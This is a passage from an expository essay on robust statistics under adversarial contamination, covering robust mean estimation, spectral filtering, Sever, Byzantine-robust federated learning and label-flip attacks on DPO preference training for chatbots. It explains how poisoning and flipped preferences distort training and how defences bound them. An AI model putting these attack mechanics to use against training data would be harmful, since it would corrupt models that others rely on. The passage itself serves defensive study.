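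An attacker who can also delete data can move each of the two distributions halfway towards the other, making them indistinguishable at a total variation distance of up to 2ε. The bound becomes Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), which also equals the median's worst case under strong contamination. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026) applies the argument to finite samples, using a slightly smaller ε because the number of examples the attacker has to replace varies by chance. The condition also explains the 9.1% limit that Kearns and Li found for classifiers, since 0.091/0.909 is 0.1.

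### Many averages at once

Suppose the data have d columns and the analyst wants the mean of each. The error is now the straight-line distance between the estimated and true lists of means. Let the clean data be normal with a variance of 1 in every direction. The total variation distance between two such distributions depends only on the distance between their means, so the lower bound is the same as before for every d. At ε = 0.05, it is 0.066.

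Simple estimators have errors far above the lower bound when d is large. The obvious one takes the median of each column separately. An attacker can put 5% of the data at points that are high in every column, which moves each median by 0.066. With d = 100, the errors combine to √100 × 0.066, or 0.66, ten times the lower bound. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, does little better, with a worst-case error of about 0.53. Every data point pulls it with the same force, but in 100 dimensions the clean points lie in almost every direction around it, so they resist a small shift only weakly.

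Discarding points that lie far from the rest does not help either. Suppose the true mean is zero, and the attacker draws each false point from the clean distribution and then makes all its coordinates positive. Every false point is as far from the centre as a typical clean point, about 10 units, and none of its coordinates is unusual. If 5% of the points are false, they move the column medians by a combined 0.60 and the ordinary mean by 0.40. In high dimensions, outliers can shift the mean a long way even when none of them can be recognised individually. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, regard this as the main difficulty of the subject.

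Chen, Gao and Ren proved how well the best estimator does under Huber contamination. Up to a constant factor, the minimax error is

√(d/n) + ε.

The first term is the usual sampling error, and the second does not depend on d. For the column medians, they found an error of order √d(1/√n + ε). With n = 40,000 and d = 100, and ignoring constants, corruption contributes more error than sampling once there are more than about 200 false rows for the column medians, or about 2,000 for the best estimator.

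Knowing more about the true mean reduces the sampling term but not the ε term. If only 10 of the mean's 10,000 coordinates differ from zero, Peng and Neykov's formula replaces d = 10,000 in the sampling term with about 79.

### Tukey's median

Tukey's median achieves the minimax rate. It is the point with the greatest depth, where the depth of a point θ is the smallest share of the data that any flat boundary through θ leaves on one side. With a single column of data, it is the ordinary median.

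A short argument bounds its error. Without corruption, the true mean has depth 1/2. After the attacker adds a share ε of false data, its depth is still at least (1 − ε)/2, so the deepest point must have at least that depth too. Suppose the deepest point lies at a distance b from the true mean. The half of space beyond it contains at most (1 − ε)(1 − Φ(b)) + ε of the data, even if all the false points are there. For this to reach (1 − ε)/2,

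Φ(b) ≤ (1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε)).

At ε = 0.05 this limits the error to 0.13 in any number of dimensions, apart from sampling error. The right-hand side reaches 1 at ε = 1/3, which is the breakdown point that Chen, Gao and Ren give. If the attacker can replace data instead, the same reasoning gives Φ(b) ≤ 1/2 + 2ε, which limits the error only when ε is below 1/4. Kamath (2024) states the guarantee for strong contamination over the same range in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*.

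The column medians have a breakdown point of 1/2, so ranking the two estimators by breakdown point alone would favor them, even though their error at ε = 0.05 and d = 100 is five times as large as the other estimator's. With only four columns, however, their worst-case error is also 0.13, and they are trivial to compute.

Computing Tukey's median is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast on every data set when d is large. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative with the same rate. It takes the ordinary median along many directions and then finds a point consistent with all of them, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. For 100 columns, 2^d is about 10³⁰. Kamath quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that the methods proposed at the time could not handle a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns. According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either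 took exponential time or had an error that grew with a power of the dimension.

Peng and Neykov's 2026 result extends the minimax rate up to a corruption fraction of one half under strong contamination. The squared error is of the order of the larger of

d/(n(1 − 2ε)) and ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

The first expression is the sampling error of a clean data set with n(1 − 2ε) rows. Each false row effectively cancels one clean row, so 10,000 rows of which 40% are false give about the same error as 2,000 clean rows. The second expression grows very slowly, and raising ε from 0.4 to 0.49 increases the corresponding error by a factor of only about 1.7. The estimator that achieves this rate compares candidate answers in a tournament. Without restrictions on the true mean, the number of candidates grows exponentially with d, so the estimator is a benchmark and not a practical method.

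### The spectral filter

In 2016 two groups found fast algorithms that avoid an error proportional to √d. Lai, Rao and Vempala achieved an error of order ε√(log d). Diakonikolas, Kamath and four colleagues removed the dependence on d in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. They looked for the direction in which the false points distort the data as a group. For normal data with a variance of 1 in every direction, Kamath's version of the algorithm works as follows.

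1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of all remaining points.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance λ. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard software finds quickly.
3. If λ is at most 1 + Cε log(1/ε), for a suitable constant C, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its distance from the mean along v.
5. Choose a cutoff beyond which there are far more points than a normal distribution allows. Remove the points beyond it and return to step 1.

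In the attack that makes all coordinates positive, with 38,000 clean rows, 2,000 false ones and d = 100, the direction of largest variance gives equal weight to every column. The clean rows have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 in that direction, but the false rows cluster around 8 because their 100 small positive coordinates add up. This raises the variance to about 4. A cutoff of 4 removes all 2,000 false rows and about six clean ones. On the next pass, the largest variance is about 1.10, which chance alone can explain. The filter stops because this is below the limit in step 3, which is 1.15 with C = 1. Filtering reduces the error of the mean from 0.40 to about 0.05, nearly all of which is sampling error.

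The filter works because false points cannot move the mean far without raising the variance. If a share ε of the points lies at an average distance D from the clean mean in some direction, they move the overall mean by εD and add at least ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance. When the variance along every direction exceeds its clean value by at most some amount s, then D is at most √(s/(ε(1 − ε))), and the shift is at most

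√(εs/(1 − ε)).

This is about ε√(log(1/ε)) when s is of the order ε log(1/ε). Deleting clean points can hide some added variance, but only of the same order, so any false points that survive the filter do little harm. The filter also stops before it runs out of clean data, because each round removes more false points than clean ones. An attacker who spreads the false points over several directions forces the filter to run more rounds.

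Kamath states the resulting guarantee as an error of the order

√(d/n) + ε√(log(1/ε)).

The filter relies on a property of the clean data called stability, which means that the mean and covariance of the clean points stay close to their true values after any small share of those points is removed. Normally distributed data have this property with high probability once n is of the order d/ε², or 40,000 in the example. The filter also requires a known clean covariance, because otherwise a direction of high variance might be genuine. If the covariance is unknown but the data are normally distributed, an algorithm can estimate it too by checking fourth moments (averages of fourth powers) much as the filter checks variances. The sampling error is then of the order √(d²/n), so 100 columns require about 100 times as much data as when the covariance is known.

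The guarantee holds only for ε below some constant. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that efficient estimators typically need ε to be well below one half. Proofs can require very small values. For example, *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) assumes a sufficiently small ε and mentions 1/300 as small enough. Such constants are chosen to make the proof convenient and probably understate how much corruption the algorithms tolerate, but above them an analyst has to rely on tests.

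Speed is less of a concern. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) uses a robust mean estimator whose running time is roughly proportional to the number of entries in the data table, provided the analyst knows an upper bound on the covariance. Such an estimator is fast enough to run repeatedly, for instance on gradients during training.

### When the clean data are not normal

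If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the minimax error rises from the order of ε to the order of √ε. The two-distribution argument shows this for ε = 0.05. One clean source always produces 0, and another produces 0 in 95% of cases and 4.47 in the other 5%, which gives it a variance of 0.95 and a mean of 0.22. An attacker who replaces the second source's large values with zeros makes the two sources indistinguishable, so every estimator has an error of at least 0.11 on one of them. In general, the rare value can be as large as 1/√ε without breaking the limit on the variance, so the gap between the means is √ε.

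A version of the spectral filter also reaches this rate. Since the uncorrupted data could have any variance up to 1, the filter accepts the data once the largest variance falls below a constant, and the formula for the shift then gives √ε. The weaker assumption makes the error much larger when ε is small. For example, at ε = 0.01, √ε is ten times ε.

Diakonikolas and Kane also consider clean data whose tails are as light as those of a normal distribution but whose exact shape is unknown. The minimax error is then of order ε√(log(1/ε)), which the filter already achieves when the covariance is known. The logarithmic factor is therefore a shortcoming of the filter only if the clean data are normal, and few analysts would rely heavily on that assumption. Some assumption about the clean data is still necessary, because if a single value with probability ε determines the mean, an attacker can delete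 every copy of it and leave no information about the mean.

### What fast algorithms give up

For exactly normal data, the error of Tukey's median does not include the factor √(log(1/ε)), which is 1.7 at ε = 0.05 and 2.1 at ε = 0.01. There is good evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid this factor under strong contamination.

The difficulty comes from the attacker's ability to delete data. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the mean along one direction without raising the variance above 1, to avoid triggering the filter. Adding 5% false data can shift the mean by only about 0.05. An attacker who replaces data can first delete the outermost 5% of the values in that direction, which lowers the variance by 0.28. Placing the replacements at 2.4 brings the variance back to about 1 and moves the mean by 0.12. The median along that direction would move by only 0.06, but the variances can no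 longer be used to find the direction in which to compute it.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, used this idea to prove a lower bound. They constructed corrupted distributions that are normal in every direction except one, where many moments (averages of powers of the data), not only the variance, match those of a normal distribution. A space of high dimension d has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and the data look almost perfectly normal along a randomly chosen one. To find the hidden direction, an algorithm must either try exponentially many directions or measure moments of a high order m, of which there are about d^m.

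The bound applies to statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through averages of functions over the examples, each accurate to within a stated tolerance. Many standard methods are of this kind, including the spectral filter. To improve the exponent 1/2 on the logarithm, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance so fine that the number of examples required grows faster than any polynomial. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also give an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε in time d^O(√(log(1/ε))), which is much faster than an exponential search. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) states the barrier as a conjecture for all polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

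The barrier disappears under Huber contamination, where a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of order ε. So whether the attacker can delete chosen data affects how hard the computation is, even though the minimax error has the same order in both models. For estimating means, I would give this difference little weight when choosing between estimators, because a factor of about two matters far less than a factor of √d.

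In other problems, a fast algorithm can match the accuracy of a slow one but needs more examples. Suppose only k of the d means differ from zero. About k log d examples are enough in principle, but Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that a fast statistical query algorithm needs nearly k². For k = 50 and d = 10,000, these are about 460 and 2,500 examples, ignoring constant factors. Estimating a covariance matrix to within a constant factor in every direction takes about d examples in principle, but nearly d² for a fast algorithm of this kind. Both gaps exist even under Huber contamination.

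### Regression

When the attacker can corrupt inputs as well as labels, an estimator based on regression depth, the counterpart of Tukey's depth, achieves the minimax rate σ(√(d/n) + ε) given earlier for label noise of size σ. However, this estimator is as hard to compute as Tukey's median. If the inputs are normal with a known covariance, a 2023 algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite reaches the optimal error under Huber contamination in nearly linear time.

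The problem is harder when the covariance of the inputs is unknown and the attacker can replace data. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) compares earlier results. An exponential-time method reaches an error of order σε with about d/ε² examples, while a polynomial-time method reaches σε log(1/ε) with about d²/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is about 40,000 examples versus 4 million. The best possible tradeoff is still unknown.

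If the attacker can change only the labels, the minimax error is lower by a slowly growing logarithmic factor (see the section on threat models). To prove this rate, Diakonikolas and colleagues let the attacker make at least 2^d candidate coefficient vectors hard to tell apart at once, because two rival distributions are not enough. Their faster estimator also refutes a claimed 2020 proof that clean inputs bring no improvement.

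This improvement is lost when computing time is limited. To reach an error of δσ with δ well below ε, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or about d^(c(ε/δ)²) examples, where c is a constant. Cutting the target error to a third therefore multiplies the exponent by nine. Least absolute deviations, which a linear program solves quickly, achieves an error of σ(√(d/n) + ε). For normal inputs that the attacker cannot change, this centuries-old method is about as good as any fast algorithm is likely to be.

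That conclusion depends on the inputs being well spread out. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and measures the squared error of the predictions on clean data. Let R be the largest size of a true prediction. If the attacker chooses which labels to corrupt, every learner has a squared error of at least the order of εR² on some data sets, however small the noise. In the paper's example, the input is 1 in a share ε of the rows and 0 in the rest, so the attacker can corrupt every informative row. If the corrupted labels are chosen at random, a polynomial-time algorithm works for any ε up to 0.499. With enough data, its typical prediction error is of the order σε√(log(1/ε)), which does not depend on R. No method that minimises a convex loss, including least absolute deviations and Huber's loss, can match this on every data set.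 The squared error of such methods can be of the order ε³Rσ, which grows with R.

### Estimators side by side

The table lists the error that corruption adds to sampling error, without constants. Clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction. "Small constant" means the proof covers ε only up to some fixed value below one half.

| Estimator | Clean data | Error from corruption | Breakdown point or proven range of ε | Computing time |
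|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Any | Unlimited | 0 | Linear |
| Column medians | Normal | ε√d | 1/2 | Nearly linear |
| Geometric median | Normal | ε√d | 1/2 | Polynomial |
| Tukey's median | Normal | ε | 1/3 for added data, proven below 1/4 for replaced data | NP-hard |
| Tournament (Peng and Neykov, 2026) | Normal | ε√(log(e/(1 − 2ε))) | 1/2 | Exponential in d |
| Spectral filter | Normal, known covariance | ε√(log(1/ε)) | Small constant | Polynomial |
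| Fast estimators for bounded covariance | Variance at most 1 | √ε | Small constant, 1/300 in a 2025 proof | Nearly linear if the bound is known |
| Regression depth | Normal inputs | σε | Small constant | Infeasible for large d |
| Fast regression, unknown input covariance | Normal inputs | σε log(1/ε), with about d²/ε² examples | Small constant | Polynomial |
| Least absolute deviations | Normal inputs, corrupted labels only | σε | Small constant | Polynomial (linear program) |
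| Truncated regression depth (2026) | Normal inputs, corrupted labels only | σε/√(log(nε²/d + e)) | Small constant | Infeasible for large d |

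## Making gradient-based training robust

A robust average can also protect learners that do not look like averages at all. Neural networks and most classifiers learn by gradient descent. For each training example, the computer works out the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter grows. It then moves the parameters w a small step against the average of the n gradients,

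w ← w − γ · (1/n) · [∇ℓ₁(w) + … + ∇ℓₙ(w)],

where γ is the step size, and repeats. Corrupted examples can affect the model only through this average, so replacing it with a robust one limits what they can do at every step.

In the earlier example of ten temperature sensors, a loss of (w − x)²/2 gives each reading x a gradient of w − x. At w = 20, the false reading of 1,000 has a gradient of −980 and the average gradient is −98, so gradient descent that uses the average raises w until it reaches the mean reading, 118. The median of the ten gradients is only −0.15, and descent that uses the median stops at the median reading, 20.15.

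Two groups published this idea independently in 2018. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) uses a robust average at every step, while *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) saves computing time by checking the gradients only after training. Later work applied robust gradients to faster forms of descent, including Newton's method in *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) and accelerated descent in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025).

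### From an accurate gradient to an accurate model

Suppose the robust average is always within g of the true gradient on the clean distribution. Descent stops where the robust average is zero, so the true gradient there has norm at most g. The shape of the risk determines what this implies about the model.

The best case is a risk shaped like a bowl, with a curvature of at least ξ in every direction (a strongly convex risk). The gradient then grows by at least ξ for every unit of distance from the best parameters w*, which gives

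‖w − w*‖ ≤ g/ξ

and a risk at most g²/(2ξ) above the minimum. If all we know about the clean gradients is that their variance is at most σ² in every direction, the best achievable g is of the order σ√ε, as for any other mean. With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and ξ = 0.5, and ignoring constants, g is 0.1 and the model lies within 0.2 of the best one. With ξ = 0.01, the same gradient error allows a distance of 10. A penalty on large parameters adds curvature and so tightens the bound, but it also moves the minimum.

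The guarantee is weaker when the risk is convex but has flat stretches. The excess risk is at most g times the distance to w*, so bounding it requires a limit on how large the parameters can get.

For neural networks the risk is not convex, so a small gradient shows only that the model is at a nearly flat point of the clean risk. That point may be a poor local minimum, or a saddle where the risk rises in some directions and falls in others. Where the basins of two minima meet, even a tiny perturbation can determine which basin training enters. The bound on g does not prevent an attacker from supplying that perturbation, and it does not rule out a backdoor.

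### Sever

Sever applies the spectral filter to gradients. It wraps around an ordinary training procedure:

1. Train on the current examples as usual, to get parameters w.
2. Compute each example's gradient at w and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them).
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component along that direction.
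5. If the scores are no larger than clean data could produce, return w. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove the examples above it and go back to step 1.

The random cutoff removes each example with a probability proportional to its score, so when false examples account for most of the total score, the filter removes more false examples than clean ones on average.

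The scores reveal harmful examples because the gradients average zero at the trained w. If the clean gradients average g in some direction, the false ones must average −g(1 − ε)/ε to cancel them. With ε = 0.01 and g = 0.5, that is −49.5, which stands out. As with the filtered mean, if no direction has a variance above V, the average clean gradient has size at most √(εV/(1 − ε)). Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a point where the average clean gradient is of order σ√ε plus any error left by the training procedure. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. The proof requires ε to be below some constant and a known limit σ² on the variance of the clean gradients at every w that training might visit.

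#### The 2018 experiments

The team tested a simpler version, which removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a few rounds. They compared it with six alternatives, including training with no defence and filtering out examples with extreme inputs, large losses or large gradients.

For spam, *Sever* tested an SVM trained on 4,137 emails from Enron, described by 5,116 features, against 96 settings of an existing poisoning attack. Without corruption, the error was 3%. With 1% false emails, the worst error was 7.3% for Sever and between 13.4% and 20.5% for the alternatives. With 3% false emails, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. The current version of the paper attributes this to some false emails that the SVM classified correctly after the first round of training, which made their gradients, and therefore their scores, zero. These emails began to do damage only after the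 filter had removed other false emails. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six attacks that had succeeded.

The second task was to predict the activity of drug compounds from 410 features, using 3,084 training compounds. The false rows clustered around an input and a label chosen so that input times label summed to roughly zero over the whole training set. This leaves no relationship for a regression to fit, so it predicts zero for every compound. With one false row for every ten clean ones (ε = 0.091), the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 on clean data. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defence because they discarded mainly clean rows, which increased the share of false ones.

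These results show that a gradient's direction carries information that its length does not, but they are weaker evidence about worst-case damage. The team chose the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, and used uncorrupted data, which a real defender would not have, to set the strength of the penalty. The theory does not cover the spam experiment, because for an SVM it requires about d/ε examples, roughly 500,000 here. Even with that many, the proven bound on excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.32 at ε = 0.01.

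Diakonikolas and colleagues also present Sever as a method for neural networks, but both experiments used linear models. A network that has memorised its training data, including the false labels, has a loss close to zero on every example. All the gradients are then close to zero too, so the scores can't separate the false examples from the rest. This is the problem of the hidden spam emails on a larger scale, and further rounds would not solve it, because the scores give the filter no basis for removing anything in the first round.

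### Training across several machines

Federated learning lets hospitals or phone owners train a shared model without pooling their data. A server sends out the current model, each participant returns the average gradient on its own data, and the server combines these gradients into one update to the model. A hostile participant can return any numbers. Computer scientists call such participants Byzantine, and write n for the total number of participants and f for the number of hostile ones.

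Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, rate a combination rule by a coefficient κ. If the honest gradients g₁, g₂, … have the average ḡ, then the rule's output F must satisfy

‖F − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest participants),

whichever n − f participants are the honest ones. The error is therefore at most √κ times the spread of the honest gradients.

Suppose f = 4 of n = 20 participants are hostile and the model has one parameter. Eight honest participants report −1 and eight report +1, so their average is 0 and their spread is 1. The four hostile participants send a very large positive number. The trimmed mean drops the four hostile values and four of the −1s, and the remaining twelve values average 0.33. The median is +1 because both middle values are +1. Krum always returns a gradient that a participant sent, here −1 or +1. The table compares these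 errors with the guarantees, where q = f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 here.

| Rule | What the server returns | κ | κ for 4 hostile of 20 | Guaranteed error | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of all gradients | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, the average without the f highest and f lowest values | 6q(1 + q) | 2.67 | 1.63 | 0.33 |
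| Coordinate-wise median | For each parameter, the median | 4(1 + q)² | 7.11 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all gradients | 4(1 + q)² | 7.11 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Krum | The gradient with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f nearest, itself included | 6(1 + q) | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Best conceivable rule | | At least q | 0.33 | 0.58 | |

The last row follows from a case in which no rule can distinguish the hostile participants from the honest ones. Sixteen participants send 0 and four send 1. If the four who sent 1 are hostile, the honest participants agree perfectly, so the rule has to return 0. If the four hostile participants are instead among those who sent 0, the rule receives the same values and still returns 0, but the honest average is 0.25. The squared error is then 0.0625, which is one third of the honest variance of 0.1875.

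When f is zero, κ is zero for the trimmed mean but still 4 for both medians and 6 for Krum. With skewed gradients, a median differs from the mean even when every participant is honest. By this measure, the trimmed mean is the best of the four when few participants are hostile.

With very few participants, there may be no choice between aggregation rules. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) trained with four, where dropping one value from each end and averaging the rest gives the same result as taking the median. The original form of Krum, which ignores one additional distant gradient compared with the version in the table, has a guarantee only for n ≥ 2f + 3, so it requires at least five participants if one is hostile.

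#### Does the coefficient predict performance?

Allouah and colleagues tested all four rules on recognising handwritten digits. Of the 17 participants, 4 were hostile, and the honest ones held very different data from one another. Without attackers, accuracy was 98%. Each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks was 58% for the geometric median, 27% for the trimmed mean, 19% for the coordinate-wise median and 10% for Krum, which is no better than guessing. Ranking the rules by κ would have put the trimmed mean first and the two medians level, so κ is a poor basis for choosing among them, at least when participants' data differ this much.

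The same paper proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients before the server applies the rule. This raised the lowest accuracies to between 70% and 79%. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached during a training run, which overstates the performance of runs that later got worse. The proof guarantees a new coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). For 4 hostile participants out of 20, this bound is 2(κ + 1), which is larger than the old κ for every rule in the table, so the proof doesn't explain the improvement. The bound is useful for large groups with a small hostile share, where it shows that mixing reduces the coefficients of the medians and Krum to the order of f/n.

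### When honest participants differ

A hospital for children and one for the elderly will send different gradients even if both are honest, and a hostile participant can hide among such differences. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe them with two numbers, G and B:

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖².

G limits how far the participants disagree at the best shared model, and B how fast the disagreement can grow away from it. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

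f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The limit is the familiar one half when B = 0, one third when B² = 1, and one quarter when B² = 2.

The proof uses three groups, which have sizes 4, 12 and 4 when 4 of 20 participants are hostile. The loss of the twelve is almost flat, so it barely differs between models. The two groups of four have steep losses, each minimised by a different model. Either of these groups could be the hostile one, and the twelve honest participants provide little evidence of which it is. B limits how much the steepness of honest losses can differ, and so how flat the loss of the twelve can be. Rare features limit a regression for much the same reason.

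With 4 hostile of 20, B² must be below 3. Proofs for actual rules demand much more, because descent is guaranteed to converge only if κB² is below 1. That means B² below 0.375 for the trimmed mean, 0.14 for the medians and 0.125 for Krum. Differences also raise the error short of the limit. The lower bound on the excess loss is proportional to

G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

which for 4 of 20 is three times as large at B² = 2 as at B = 0.

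In an experiment on digits in which each participant held examples of a single digit, all four rules failed once more than a quarter of the participants were hostile, even with mixing. The theory allows for such a failure, but an analyst can't easily predict it because the server doesn't know which gradients are honest and so cannot measure B directly. For convex losses, B² is at most 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any participant's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the shared loss. If L is ten times μ, this bound guarantees tolerance only up to a hostile fraction of 1/21, though the true limit may be much higher.

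### Corrupted data instead of hostile machines

An attacker who can only corrupt a participant's data has less freedom than one who controls the participant's machine, because the participant still computes gradients correctly from the corrupted data. In early tests reported in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), a leading data-poisoning attack had limited success against robust combination rules, while manipulated updates raised the error substantially.

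Later work narrowed the gap between data poisoning and gradient attacks. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that an attacker can turn any gradient attack into false data when each participant trains a personalised model, provided the system learns well from honest data. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) converted gradient attacks into damaging data for non-convex models too. The weak results of 2019 therefore reflect the attacks used then at least as much as any protection from limiting attackers to corrupting data.

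For the training loss, a defence against hostile machines is also the right one against false data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, show that the best achievable error has the same order in both cases. They also cover an attacker who corrupts all the data of f participants and b of the m examples at every other one. The error is then of the order

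(f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ,

where ζ² is the variance between participants' gradients and σ² the variance between examples at one participant. If ζ² is four times σ², corrupting a tenth of the data does four times as much harm when the attacker concentrates it in a tenth of the participants. Robust combination at the server covers only the first term. The second requires each participant to use a robust average of its own examples as well.

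In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) measure how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes, which bounds the gap between training loss and risk, the expected loss on new data. Suppose f of n participants are corrupted, the loss is convex, and the training rule keeps the n − f most consistent gradients. False data then add a term of order f/(n − f) to the possible change, while hostile machines add a term of at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up a third of the participants. With 7 corrupted participants of 20, these terms are 0.54 and 1.08, before constants. Unlike false data, which are fixed before training starts, a hostile machine can watch the training and change its behaviour in response to a single honest example. Below one third, as with 4 of 20, it remains unproven whether hostile machines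 have a larger effect than false data.

An analyst who holds all the data in one place can treat each example as a participant, with f = εn. The coefficients are then small, at 0.06 for the trimmed mean with ε = 0.01, but the error bound also scales with the spread of the gradients, which combines the variance of all parameters. With d parameters whose gradients each have a variance of 1, the spread is √d, so for d = 100 the error bound is 2.5, while the spectral filter's is of the order of 0.1. For a model with millions of parameters, combining gradients one parameter at a time gives almost no guarantee.

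### Training on corrupted preferences

Companies train chatbots on pairs of answers, each pair labelled with the answer a person preferred. An attacker among the annotators can flip labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on such pairs to make preferred answers more likely, relative to a fixed reference model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who flips at most K of N labels.

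The analysis assumes a log-linear model, in which the log-odds between two answers are the parameters times v, the difference between the answers' features. The gradient for a pair is then −β(1 − p)v, where p is the probability that DPO's formula gives to the recorded preference and β is a constant that sets how closely training keeps to the reference model. Flipping the label changes the gradient to βpv, a difference of βv whatever the current parameters. The defender can therefore compute before training how much each flip could change the gradient, and the size of this change is the same even if someone has already flipped the label.

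Yang and colleagues' method, Trim-K, drops the K pairs with the largest β‖v‖ and trains on the rest, without trying to identify the flipped pairs. The proven bound on the gradient error has two parts, one for the flips that survive and one for the clean information lost. If N = 10,000, K = 100, the dropped pairs have an average β‖v‖ of 0.15 and the largest remaining value is 0.1, the surviving flips contribute at most 0.0010 and the lost information at most 0.0025. With no defence, 100 flips could shift the average gradient by at most 0.0015. The general bound for Trim-K is always larger than the one for doing nothing, so it can't justify trimming. Trimming helps in the worst case only if the dropped pairs resemble the rest closely enough that little is lost, and nobody can check that without clean labels. In experiments on three preference data sets, they found trimming most useful when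 the attacker flipped mainly high-impact pairs.

The resulting bound on the model's parameters is even weaker because, as with any strongly convex loss, it requires dividing by the curvature, which here is proportional to β². With β = 0.1 and 100 features, the curvature in the example is at most 0.000025, and the surviving flips alone allow a parameter error of 40, enough to reverse almost any preference. Penalizing large parameters adds curvature but also introduces some bias. Real language models are not log-linear, and the paper's tests on models that aren't log-linear cover only small ones.

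Other recent work on preferences measures robustness differently. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) looks for a training objective whose influence function goes to zero for extreme flipped labels, like that of a redescending estimator. An influence function describes the effect of a vanishingly small share of flipped labels, not of 1% or 5%. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) lets the attacker corrupt a fraction ε of the preference data arbitrarily, in a setting where several agents learn together. How the error grows with ε depends on how much of the possible behaviour the data cover. With full coverage, the best possible error is proportional to ε, while with narrower coverage, earlier methods for a single learner reach an error proportional to √ε. At ε = 0.01, these errors are 0.01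 and 0.1, before constants.

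## Comparing classifiers by their worst-case error

A bound on the gradient error limits how much an attacker can affect training, but people who use a classifier want to know how often it will be wrong. A classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the clean distribution. The worst case covers every clean distribution and every allowed attack, as it does for estimators, and also every true labelling. Unlike the angle between coefficient vectors, worst-case error can be used to compare a decision tree with a linear rule.

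The theory starts from a class of possible rules, such as all linear classifiers, and assumes that one of them labels every clean input correctly. The learner is given the class but not the correct rule. Every guarantee below includes a small extra error α, which shrinks as the sample grows. The rate depends on the VC dimension V of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on inputs with 100 features have a VC dimension of 101.

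### What empirical risk minimisation guarantees

Suppose an attacker replaces 100 of 1,000 clean emails with false ones. The true rule misclassifies at most the 100 false emails. Empirical risk minimisation picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes, so that rule also makes at most 100. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* that nothing controls where those mistakes fall, and all 100 could be on clean emails still in the data. The rule may also be wrong about the 100 clean emails the attacker removed, which the learner never saw. That makes up to 200 mistakes on the original 1,000, or an error of 2ε, where ε is the fraction of emails replaced.

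Under malicious noise, the 900 remaining clean emails are a fair sample, so the error is at most 100/900, the same ε/(1 − ε) as in the earlier bound for networks. If the attacker can only change labels, the chosen rule and the true rule each disagree with at most 100 of the labels, so they can disagree with each other on up to 200 emails, which is 2ε again.

The same counting argument works when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule has an error of b on clean data, empirical risk minimisation has an error of at most b + 2ε under strong contamination. With b = 0.03 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 23%.

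### An attack that defeats every fixed answer

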